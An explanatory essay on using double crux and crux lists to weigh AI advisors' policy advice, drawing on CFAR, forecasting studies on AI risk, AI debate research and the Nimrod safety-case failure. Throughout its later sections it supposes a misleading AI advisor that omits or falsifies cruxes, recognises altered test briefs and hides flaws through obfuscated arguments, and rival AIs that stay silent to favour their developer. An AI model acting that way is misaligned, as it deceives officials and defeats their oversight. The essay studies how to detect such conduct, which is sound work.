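The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed double crux for two people who disagree. In CFAR's 2016 public account of the method, Duncan Sabien uses the example of two people who disagree about whether middle school students should wear uniforms. They look for a second claim that they disagree about and that could change either person's mind about uniforms. One candidate is that uniforms blur class distinctions by making it harder for students to judge each other's clothes. This claim is a double crux if the supporter would stop supporting uniforms if they learned it was false, and the opponent would accept uniforms if they learned it was true.

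The two people first make their disagreement specific, preferably by choosing an action or a test case. Each then lists their cruxes separately, and they compare lists. When they find a shared crux, they imagine it settled each way and check whether they would change their minds. If either of them would not, they keep looking.

Suppose Maria, from the ministry's safety team, wants the six-month review and Tom, from the trade department, opposes it. Maria says she would drop the rule if outside reviewers never found anything that developers had missed. Tom already expects reviewers to find things, but he objects that developers will release their models abroad first. He says he would accept the rule if they didn't. Maria says she would drop it if they did, because it would then protect too few people. To make the claim testable, they reword it as "within two years, at least half of the developers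 that now release here first will release a frontier model abroad first".

They then imagine each answer. When Tom pictures the developers staying, he notices he still dislikes the rule, because small companies could not afford to wait six months. He had not realised how much this mattered to him. If the ministry had immediately paid for a study of developers' plans, the study would have answered the question, but the argument would have continued.

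### How much an answer can close the gap

Sabien counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone tests it, because the two people now agree on what each answer would mean. The table shows why that agreement matters. It lists the probability that Maria and each of two versions of Tom assign to the rule making the country safer.

| | Chance that developers stay | Rule works if they stay | Rule works if they leave | Rule works overall |
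|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Tom, with no other doubts | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| Tom, with other doubts | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |

If Tom has no other doubts, he and Maria are 48 points apart only because they expect developers to behave differently, and learning whether developers will stay would bring them into agreement either way. If he has other doubts, they start 56 points apart and would still be 40 points apart after learning that developers will stay. Maria thinks developers are likely to stay, so she expects an average gap of 32 points once the question is settled, while Tom, who thinks it less likely, expects an average gap of 8.

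Now suppose that Tom agrees with Maria that developers have an 80% chance of staying, but has other doubts. His overall probability is then 42%, 32 points below hers. Although the question is relevant to both of them, the average gap after they learn the answer is still 32 points, because they already agreed on how likely each answer was.

### What the method asks of both people

Sabien sets four conditions. Each person must be able to think they might be wrong, assume the other is arguing in good faith, believe the question has a true answer, and be curious about it. The method works best when both people know it and have agreed to use it. If only one does, a request to discuss underlying reasons can sound like a trap to someone who is already angry.

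People also need to know their own reasons. Sabien concedes that CFAR's teaching was weakest on how to find cruxes. Some people identify theirs easily, but others feel that their position is too basic to break down. Two people may also each have about eight reasons, any five of which would be enough to support their position, like the ten weak signs in favour of outside review. He advises them to say so and carry on as best they can.

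In a later version for CFAR's handbook, posted on LessWrong, Sabien says a session can also fall short because the two people run out of time, or because they check the shared claim and one of them still hasn't changed their mind. A commenter who had tried the method with several other people describes a different problem. He compares their topic to judging whether a surgeon is cutting correctly when nobody present has studied medicine. The group kept searching their existing beliefs for a testable claim when they should have opened a textbook. The ministry's official could easily make the same mistake on a technical question.

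Neither of Sabien's accounts cites a controlled trial of double crux. In the handbook he reports "some preliminary success" but says the technique "has yet to receive formal study". The case for it therefore rests on its teachers' experience, mostly with people who chose to attend a reasoning workshop and may have been unusually willing to change their minds.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

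The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a related approach on a strategic question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. An article on the project followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants looked for questions that would usually have an answer by 2030 and would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by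 2100. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The sceptics' median estimate was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but the arguments may not have caused much of this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

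The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned group. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

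Some questions mattered more to individuals. In the researchers' example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower this estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. By the entropy formula, learning the answer removes about 5% of this person's uncertainty on average. The researchers found a question at least this informative for half or more of each group.

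The groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment, meaning whether developers can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that investigating what one group was unsure about would, in many cases, not persuade the other. Near-term economic effects, a common topic in public debate, were not strong cruxes for either group.

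The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to bring them much closer. The institute's 2022 tournament on risks to humanity may help explain why. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament often made similar short-term forecasts about AI but disagreed about extinction. If two groups expect the same events by 2030, learning what happened cannot bring them closer on average, as with Maria and Tom when both put the chance of developers staying at 80%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion during the tournament, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

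The groups in the later project differed much more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Events before 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is better.

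This study measured how participants expected to react to answers, because most of the questions will not resolve until 2030. It cannot show what happens once people settle their cruxes. It also had no comparison group that discussed AI risk without looking for cruxes. The researchers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, whereas two departments of the same ministry would probably start closer together.

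Scientists who can run an experiment together may do better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said beliefs had not changed, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of the last group said their experiments had shown when each side's theory holds. The respondents were judging their own and their opponents' open-mindedness, so their answers are weak evidence of how many people changed their minds.

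### Searching for better questions

The institute also tested whether interviews could produce more informative cruxes. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate. Interviewees could then add events that would matter if an earlier one had happened, so the events formed a tree.

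The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and how their view of extinction would change if the event did or did not happen. For comparison, they did the same for the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative.

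The best of these questions was whether AI systems would freeze people's assets, prevent them from voting, or do similar things on a large scale. Its answer would be worth 3.55% as much to the superforecasters as knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The answer to the most informative question from the websites would be worth 0.28% as much. These figures support asking people directly what would change their minds, since the questions that attract the most attention may reveal little. But even the answer to the better question would leave nearly all the uncertainty unresolved.

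The method took more than 20 interviews and a lot of work to write the questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could reduce this effort. Whether the questions are as informative as they look depends on how well eight people predicted their own reactions to events that have not happened yet.

*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests that someone who disagrees with a tree could keep its structure and fill in their own probabilities. The same post warns that people who disagree often see the world differently to begin with. In that case, a tree built around one person's questions may have no place for the other's reasons.

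### What podcast guests leave unstated

Public debates provide evidence on a larger scale, although nobody in them is trying to find a double crux. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025, revised September 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI in episodes from 2018 to early 2026. Two models separately summarised each guest's views and extracted the conclusions and premises, and a third combined their work. The models also labelled each premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.

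Of 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, 76% depended on at least one premise that the guest had not stated. Guests stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts, but left out about a third of their causal claims and about 40% of their definitions and value judgments. If AI advisors do the same, an official who reads only their written advice will see most of the facts but miss many of the judgments that connect those facts to the recommendation.

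The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and had the models find where they conflicted. They called a conflict a root if settling another conflict would not resolve it. On existential risk, 40.1% of the roots were causal claims, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were facts and 11.1% were value judgments. Disputes about jobs depended even more on forecasts, while disputes about whether AI companions are good for people depended more on values and definitions. On AI companions, the two arguments contradicted each other in only about a quarter of the opposing pairs, compared with 82% on existential risk. In the remaining pairs, both arguments could have been right, so evidence for one would not have refuted the other.

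In one pair, Yann LeCun argues that AI risks are manageable and Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models found seven conflicts and traced them to three roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether good AI systems could stop dangerous ones before the harm became irreversible;
- whether people's past success in countering new technologies is a guide to a risk that allows no second chance.

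Koçak and colleagues describe the roots as specific questions that people can research. That seems right for the first, but the third is about how closely AI resembles earlier technologies, and two people could know the whole history of those technologies and still disagree. According to the models' output, settling the first root would also remove the four conflicts that are not roots. Nobody has tested this by settling that root and then asking LeCun and Yampolskiy whether they still disagree about the other four.

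Two doctoral students checked the first stage of the analysis. They reviewed 200 arguments extracted from 30 summaries, found none that were invented, and accepted 196 without reservation. This is a good result, but the students had already reviewed an earlier version of the system on the same 30 summaries, and the researchers had improved it between the two reviews. The students compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, so they would not have seen what the summaries left out. They did not check the later stages, in which the models paired the arguments and classified the conflicts.

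The 76% figure also depends on how the models interpreted each argument. The models filled in missing premises on the assumption that the guest was trying to be coherent, and a stricter or more generous reader would have added a different number of premises. Koçak and colleagues note that they studied the reasons people expressed, which may not be the reasons that convinced those people.

They also note that the institute's adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion, that people who disagree about AI risk differ mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs and less in their morals. But settling the best shared crux in that project would close only about 5% of the gap by 2030. A ministry that has to decide this year may find a dispute about the distant future as hard to settle as one about values.

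### When only the advisor lists its cruxes

Double crux depends on each person reporting honestly what would change their mind. A crux list comes from one side only, and the official's decision may depend on claims that aren't on it. For example, she may have watched two earlier licensing schemes fail because the ministry could not keep trained staff. She could confirm every claim on the advisor's list and still have good reason to reject the rule.

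Sabien recommends that people write down their own cruxes before hearing the other person's, so that they don't simply adopt what they hear. The official could do the same before opening the advisor's list. If a claim appears only on her list, the advisor may have overlooked it or may not know it. Before spending a week on a claim that appears only on the advisor's list, she should ask why it matters.

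The official then has to decide whether to show the advisor her list. An honest advisor could use it to address what actually worries her, which is the main benefit of double crux. But a misleading advisor would learn exactly what it needs to convince her of. Sabien says that people who are arguing to win hide the structure of their beliefs so that opponents won't know what to attack, and may bury their true crux among eleven supporting points. The official can reduce the risk by getting the advisor's list first and sharing hers only with a colleague who will check the advice.

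Sabien defends the assumption of good faith with an analogy to a bag of marbles, 70% black and 30% white. Someone guessing the colour of each marble should say black every time, because sometimes guessing white leads to more mistakes. He argues that we likewise misjudge the fewest people by assuming good faith unless we have clear evidence against it.

The argument counts every mistake equally, but some of the ministry's mistakes may be worse than others. Suppose that trusting an honest advisor gains 1 and trusting a misleading one loses 5. Even if 70% of advisors are honest, trust without checking is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 on average. Mistakes about some people also need not affect the rest, but if many ministries use the same misleading AI system, they will all be wrong together.

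### Using a disagreement that nobody has settled

Defenders of crux lists can reply that the official benefits from knowing where a disagreement lies, even if nobody resolves it. Koçak and colleagues argue that policymakers and other observers can use a map of a debate whether or not the debaters agree.

For example, the official might find that a disagreement between two departments does not affect the decision. With the payoffs used earlier, the ministry should adopt the rule if there is more than a 29% chance that reviewers catch faults that developers miss. If the safety team puts this chance at 90% and the trade department at 40%, both should support the rule, but they should vote differently if their estimates are 35% and 25%, even though these are much closer. One sceptic in the institute's project similarly wrote about AI risk that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the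 same policy response as a 25% chance.

When a disagreement does affect the decision, the ministry can sometimes write the crux into the policy. Maria and Tom could agree that the review requirement will lapse if, within two years, half the developers release a model abroad first. Maria would expect the requirement to survive and Tom would expect it to lapse, but both could vote for it. They would need to watch for developers going abroad just to end the requirement, and Tom would still want an exemption for small companies.

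## Can a misstated crux list be caught?

Maria and Tom can write a crux into the policy only if they know about it. If the advisor's list leaves out developers' internal use of new models, the ministry could draft a careful rule that lapses on the wrong condition. The official therefore needs ways to check the list.

### Lists written before anyone sees the advisor's

Besides writing down her own cruxes first, the official can ask two colleagues and two other AI systems to write lists before they see the advisor's. Suppose each of the four has an independent 30% chance of thinking of internal use. The chance of catching the omission would then be 30% with one extra list and 76% with four.

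This check can turn up claims that aren't on the advisor's map, but honest lists differ too. Reber and colleagues found that the cruxes a model names in advance poorly match its own later disagreements, so four lists of five cruxes could easily give the official 15 new claims to consider. She can discard those that wouldn't change her decision, but she has to identify them herself.

### Changing a premise and running the advisor again

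She can test the remaining claims by changing the brief and running the advisor again. This is most useful for claims that the advisor left out or marked as settled. Suppose the advisor recommends the rule in 80% of runs, but in only 50% when told that developers have refused to repair faults. Then repairs are a crux of its advice, even if it didn't list them as one.

She would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large at the usual 5% threshold. Testing every claim on a 40-claim map would take about 1,600 runs, plus the runs with the original brief. Even if none of the claims mattered, about two would appear to matter by chance.

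The test can also expose listed cruxes that do not affect the recommendation. If the advisor still recommends the rule whichever claim she reverses, it may be steering her towards that rule. But two of the claims may each independently justify the rule, so she should reverse both together before drawing a conclusion.

A misleading advisor might recognise the altered brief. If the brief says that developers refused to repair faults, for example, an advisor that can search the web may notice that nobody reported the refusal. It could then change its recommendation to match its crux list. Comparing many rollouts avoids this problem because every run gets the same true brief, but an advisor with a consistent aim can leave out the same claim every time.

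### Checking claims at random

A misleading advisor can put a false claim where it expects nobody to look. The official can prevent this by randomly choosing which claims to check. The table shows her chance of finding at least one false claim on a map of 40 claims, assuming she recognises every false claim she checks.

| False claims among the 40 | She checks 8 | She checks 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
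| 2 | 36% | 76% |
| 5 | 69% | 98% |

If a single false claim is enough to reverse the recommendation, checking eight of the 40 claims at random will miss it four times out of five. She would have to check 36 to have a 90% chance of finding it. Random audits are more likely to catch a false claim over many recommendations. If the advisor put one false claim in each of ten recommendations, checking eight claims each time would give an 89% chance of exposing at least one. By then the ministry might have adopted several bad rules, but the prospect of losing the contract might deter a developer.

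An audit of this kind can never find an omission, because the official can draw only claims that are on the map.

### Scoring old lists against events

The ministry can keep every crux list and review it once events have answered the questions. This would reveal an advisor that habitually lists questions whose answers change nobody's mind. Dai and colleagues used a market price to measure such changes. The ministry has no such price, but officials could write down how likely they think a rule is to work before and after learning each answer.

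An AI system could do much of the clerical work. Dai and colleagues compared their automated resolver with human checks on about 20 cruxes from each model, and the two agreed 92.6% of the time.

However, a ministry may get only a few answers a year, and its officials' opinions may depend partly on the advisor's account of the subject. An advisor could also give good lists for questions that events will soon settle and mislead only on the others. An omitted crux can't be scored, so after each failure someone has to ask what the list should have included.

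### Why one omission proves little

If one of these checks reveals that the list lacked a main crux, the official can add the crux and investigate it without knowing why the advisor left it out. But she needs to know why to decide whether to keep using the advisor, and this is hard to judge because the omission could be an honest mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of advisors are dishonest and always omit a main crux, while honest advisors omit one 40% of the time. Of 1,000 advisors, 50 dishonest ones and 380 honest ones would omit a main crux, so an omission raises the probability that an advisor is dishonest from 5% to only about 12%. The table shows how this probability changes with repeated omissions, and how much stronger the evidence would be if honest advisors omitted main cruxes less often.

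| Omissions in a row | Honest advisors omit a main crux 40% of the time | Honest advisors omit one 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 34% |
| 2 | 25% | 84% |
| 3 | 45% | 98% |

Better honest advisors would thus make dishonest ones easier to identify. But the table treats honest mistakes as independent, and an honest advisor with a blind spot will repeat the same mistake. A dishonest advisor can also make itself harder to identify by misleading only occasionally. If it misleads on one recommendation in ten and otherwise behaves like an honest advisor that omits a main crux 40% of the time, an omission raises the probability that it is dishonest only from 5% to 5.7%.

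### Paying a rival to find the missing crux

A rival AI system can search for omissions with more time and knowledge than the official has. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using such rivalry in a method called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a weaker judge picks a winner, and developers train the systems to win by scoring them on the result.

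*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a scoring scheme that would suit cases where a crux is missing. One system makes a proposal, and the other can answer with a "defeater", an explanation of why the proposal fails. In the ministry's case, the rival might say that most of the danger arises while developers use a model internally, before any review. If the official finds this decisive, the rival gains 1 point and the advisor loses 2. The advisor can then concede without losing more points or try to refute the objection. If the refutation succeeds, the advisor gains 1 point and the rival loses 2. A rival that can convince the official with an invented objection therefore gains points on average only if the chance of a refutation is below one half.

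The scheme assumes that someone can find and explain the flaws in any bad proposal or bad objection. If no one could do this for bad objections, a rival could make the official investigate one false crux after another.

Most debate proposals use zero-sum scores, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. The essay quotes an argument by Vojtech Kovarik that other schemes can give debaters a reason to keep quiet about flaws. For example, pointing out a flaw might raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, the debater does better by saying nothing. After a discussion with a reader, the essay's author conceded that the essay gave little reason to abandon zero-sum scores.

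The rules of a debate can also deal with some subtler misstatements. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater's claims were sometimes all true but misleading together. They responded by having the debaters also argue about which overall answer the claims in that round best supported.

To deal with vague wording, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which can't pick the most convenient meaning because it doesn't know what part of the argument is now in dispute. The ministry could ask a saved copy of its advisor what it meant by "serious fault" before telling it what reviewers had found.

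### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

They use RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor with known methods, to illustrate the problem. An honest debater can show with a standard test that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, and offers as proof the claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors. If the dishonest debater splits the range into 1,000 parts, at least 998 of the 1,000 claims will be true, because the number has only two prime factors. A judge who checks a few parts will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

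Barnes and Christiano call this example simplistic, since a judge might notice that one side's proof is much easier to check than the other's. But they could also construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim implies the answer, then repeats this many times. By the end, the debater has probably assumed something false, but may not know where.

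An advisor might similarly support the ministry's rule with a 200-step estimate of its benefits. A rival that has seen similar rules fail may be confident that the total is wrong, but able to say only that each step has a small chance of error, which is also true of an honest estimate of that length. If one step is wrong and the official checks 20, she has a 10% chance of finding it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the AI system can't write out its whole argument. An argument that is short for the system can become impossibly long when every step must be simple enough for a person to judge, so a debate has to follow a limited path through it.

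Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust only arguments in which random checking would find a flaw. Some are short enough for this to work, and others fail only if many steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. Asking for a short crux list doesn't solve this, because the advisor can name a single crux that depends on all 200 steps. But the official can treat such a crux as unsettled.

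### A rival that only has to estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes the rival's task easier. One AI system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The rival, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability, not find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and divides it further. In each round, the prover gains points if it correctly predicts the direction of an inconsistency between the estimator's old and new probabilities. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimate.

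Suppose a dishonest prover offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator can reject the overall claim and give each subclaim a 25% chance of being false. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, but it can only guess which one to challenge. It will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by 25 points. If it does the same in the next round, the estimate will be off by at most about 6 points. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't locate itself.

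Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under two main assumptions. The prover must be able to answer all the subclaims correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cause only small errors in the conclusion. They measure stability with a number ρ, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

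In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. By the same reasoning, the case for outside review that rests on three joint premises has ρ = 3, because it fails if one of the three is false. The case that rests on ten weak signs has ρ = 2, because half of them would have to fail.

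An estimator can defeat a dishonest prover on average even if the argument is unstable, but an honest prover may lose with a correct argument that depends on precise probabilities. The reward for honesty also shrinks quickly in long arguments. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the decomposition, so with ρ = 4 and d = 3 the guarantee is 1/256. The limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

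In a revision dated July 2026, the researchers report that an earlier version defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect, and that they have fixed the error.

The result gives the ministry a reason to hope that developers could train more honest advisors. The ministry can't use it to certify a particular recommendation, because it concerns average rewards over many questions. It also assumes that human judgment is correct in the last round. The researchers leave open how to handle people's systematic errors and debaters that hide information in the subclaims, and both problems would affect a crux list.

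### What trials of debate have tested

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Participants chose which of two statements was true, read or took part in an exchange about them, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. For comparison, some participants questioned a single AI advisor that argued for one side, sometimes the wrong one.

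| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single advisor | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then the researchers combined their votes, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Reading a debate improved people's accuracy, while the single advisor made no reliable difference. But the debate readers started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may be regression to the mean. They also finished less than 8 percentage points above chance. Confidence was a useful signal of accuracy. When people were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% of their judgments were correct, though these were only 28% of the total.

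The results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The ministry therefore has some reason to keep a person as the judge, although GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the people even before it read a debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar benefit for people judging factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while a single advisor that argued for the right answer half the time reduced it by 1.3%. AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

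Stronger advisors may be harder to oversee by any of these methods. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues, who compared oversight in four games, including debate and a wargame. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

Both trials with human judges used factual questions with known answers, not strategic advice. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the researchers also told the debaters which statement to defend, whereas a rival looking for a missing crux is given no such statement. The trials support using debate to settle a factual crux that somebody has already named, such as whether reviewers catch faults that developers miss, but they don't show that a rival would have named internal use as a crux.

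### Rivals with the same blind spots

Rivals may also overlook the same things. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival AI system notices an omitted crux half the time. If three rivals' errors are independent, at least one will notice it 88% of the time. But suppose instead that all the rivals miss 40% of omitted cruxes because they learned from similar material, and that each notices 83% of the rest. Each rival still notices about half of all omitted cruxes, but the chance that at least one of the three notices a given crux falls to 60%, and adding more rivals hardly raises it.

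Carro and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that variety matters. They had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. In panels that mixed several companies' models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not come entirely from using different models.

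Discussion among copies sometimes suppressed a correct answer. In three-judge panels, a judge that was the only one right gave way 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was the only one wrong corrected itself 17.7% of the time. The mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. The official would therefore do better to collect crux lists separately and keep every claim that appears on any of them than to ask several copies to agree on one list.

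Shared aims are harder to deal with than shared ignorance. Suppose the advisor and its rival come from the same developer, and both have learned to favour rules that hold back the developer's competitors. The rival may notice that internal use is missing from the list and say nothing, because it prefers the rule to the points it would earn for reporting the omission. Using another company's system reduces this risk, but that company may want the same rule, and the two systems may have learned from much of the same text. It therefore helps to add a human reader with a different interest in the outcome, such as Tom in the trade department.

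### A safety case that passed review

An independent reviewer also has to read the argument. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, investigated the wider causes.

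The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe. BAE Systems drew up most of it, a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what went wrong. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was both. At the handover meetings, BAE Systems deliberately concealed how much work was unfinished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports, and the Ministry of Defence team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

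Army Technology reports that the team's leader said they had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". He said a higher grade would have led to further action.

A small random audit would have revealed that the work was unfinished. With 40% of the hazards open, checking five at random would have given about a 92% chance of finding at least one open hazard. The later misjudgment of H73 was more like the single false claim on a map of 40 claims. Only someone who knew the aircraft and doubted the rating could have found it, but the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

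In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave says that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process instead of substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave also warns about diagrams that resemble argument maps. Some he had seen were yards long, and they started from the claim that the equipment was safe, which encouraged people to look for ways to support it.

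The review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to make people examine how a system could fail. It also recommended that the armed forces or their regulator write these cases themselves, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. In *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech that the Judiciary of England and Wales published, Haddon-Cave says the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

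The ministry could likewise ask its advisor to list the ways the rule could fail, and ask people who work with frontier models to write their own lists. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's base had helped with the aircraft's safety case, and few knew it existed. An engineer at an AI developer would probably know, without an argument map, that colleagues use a new model for months before its release.
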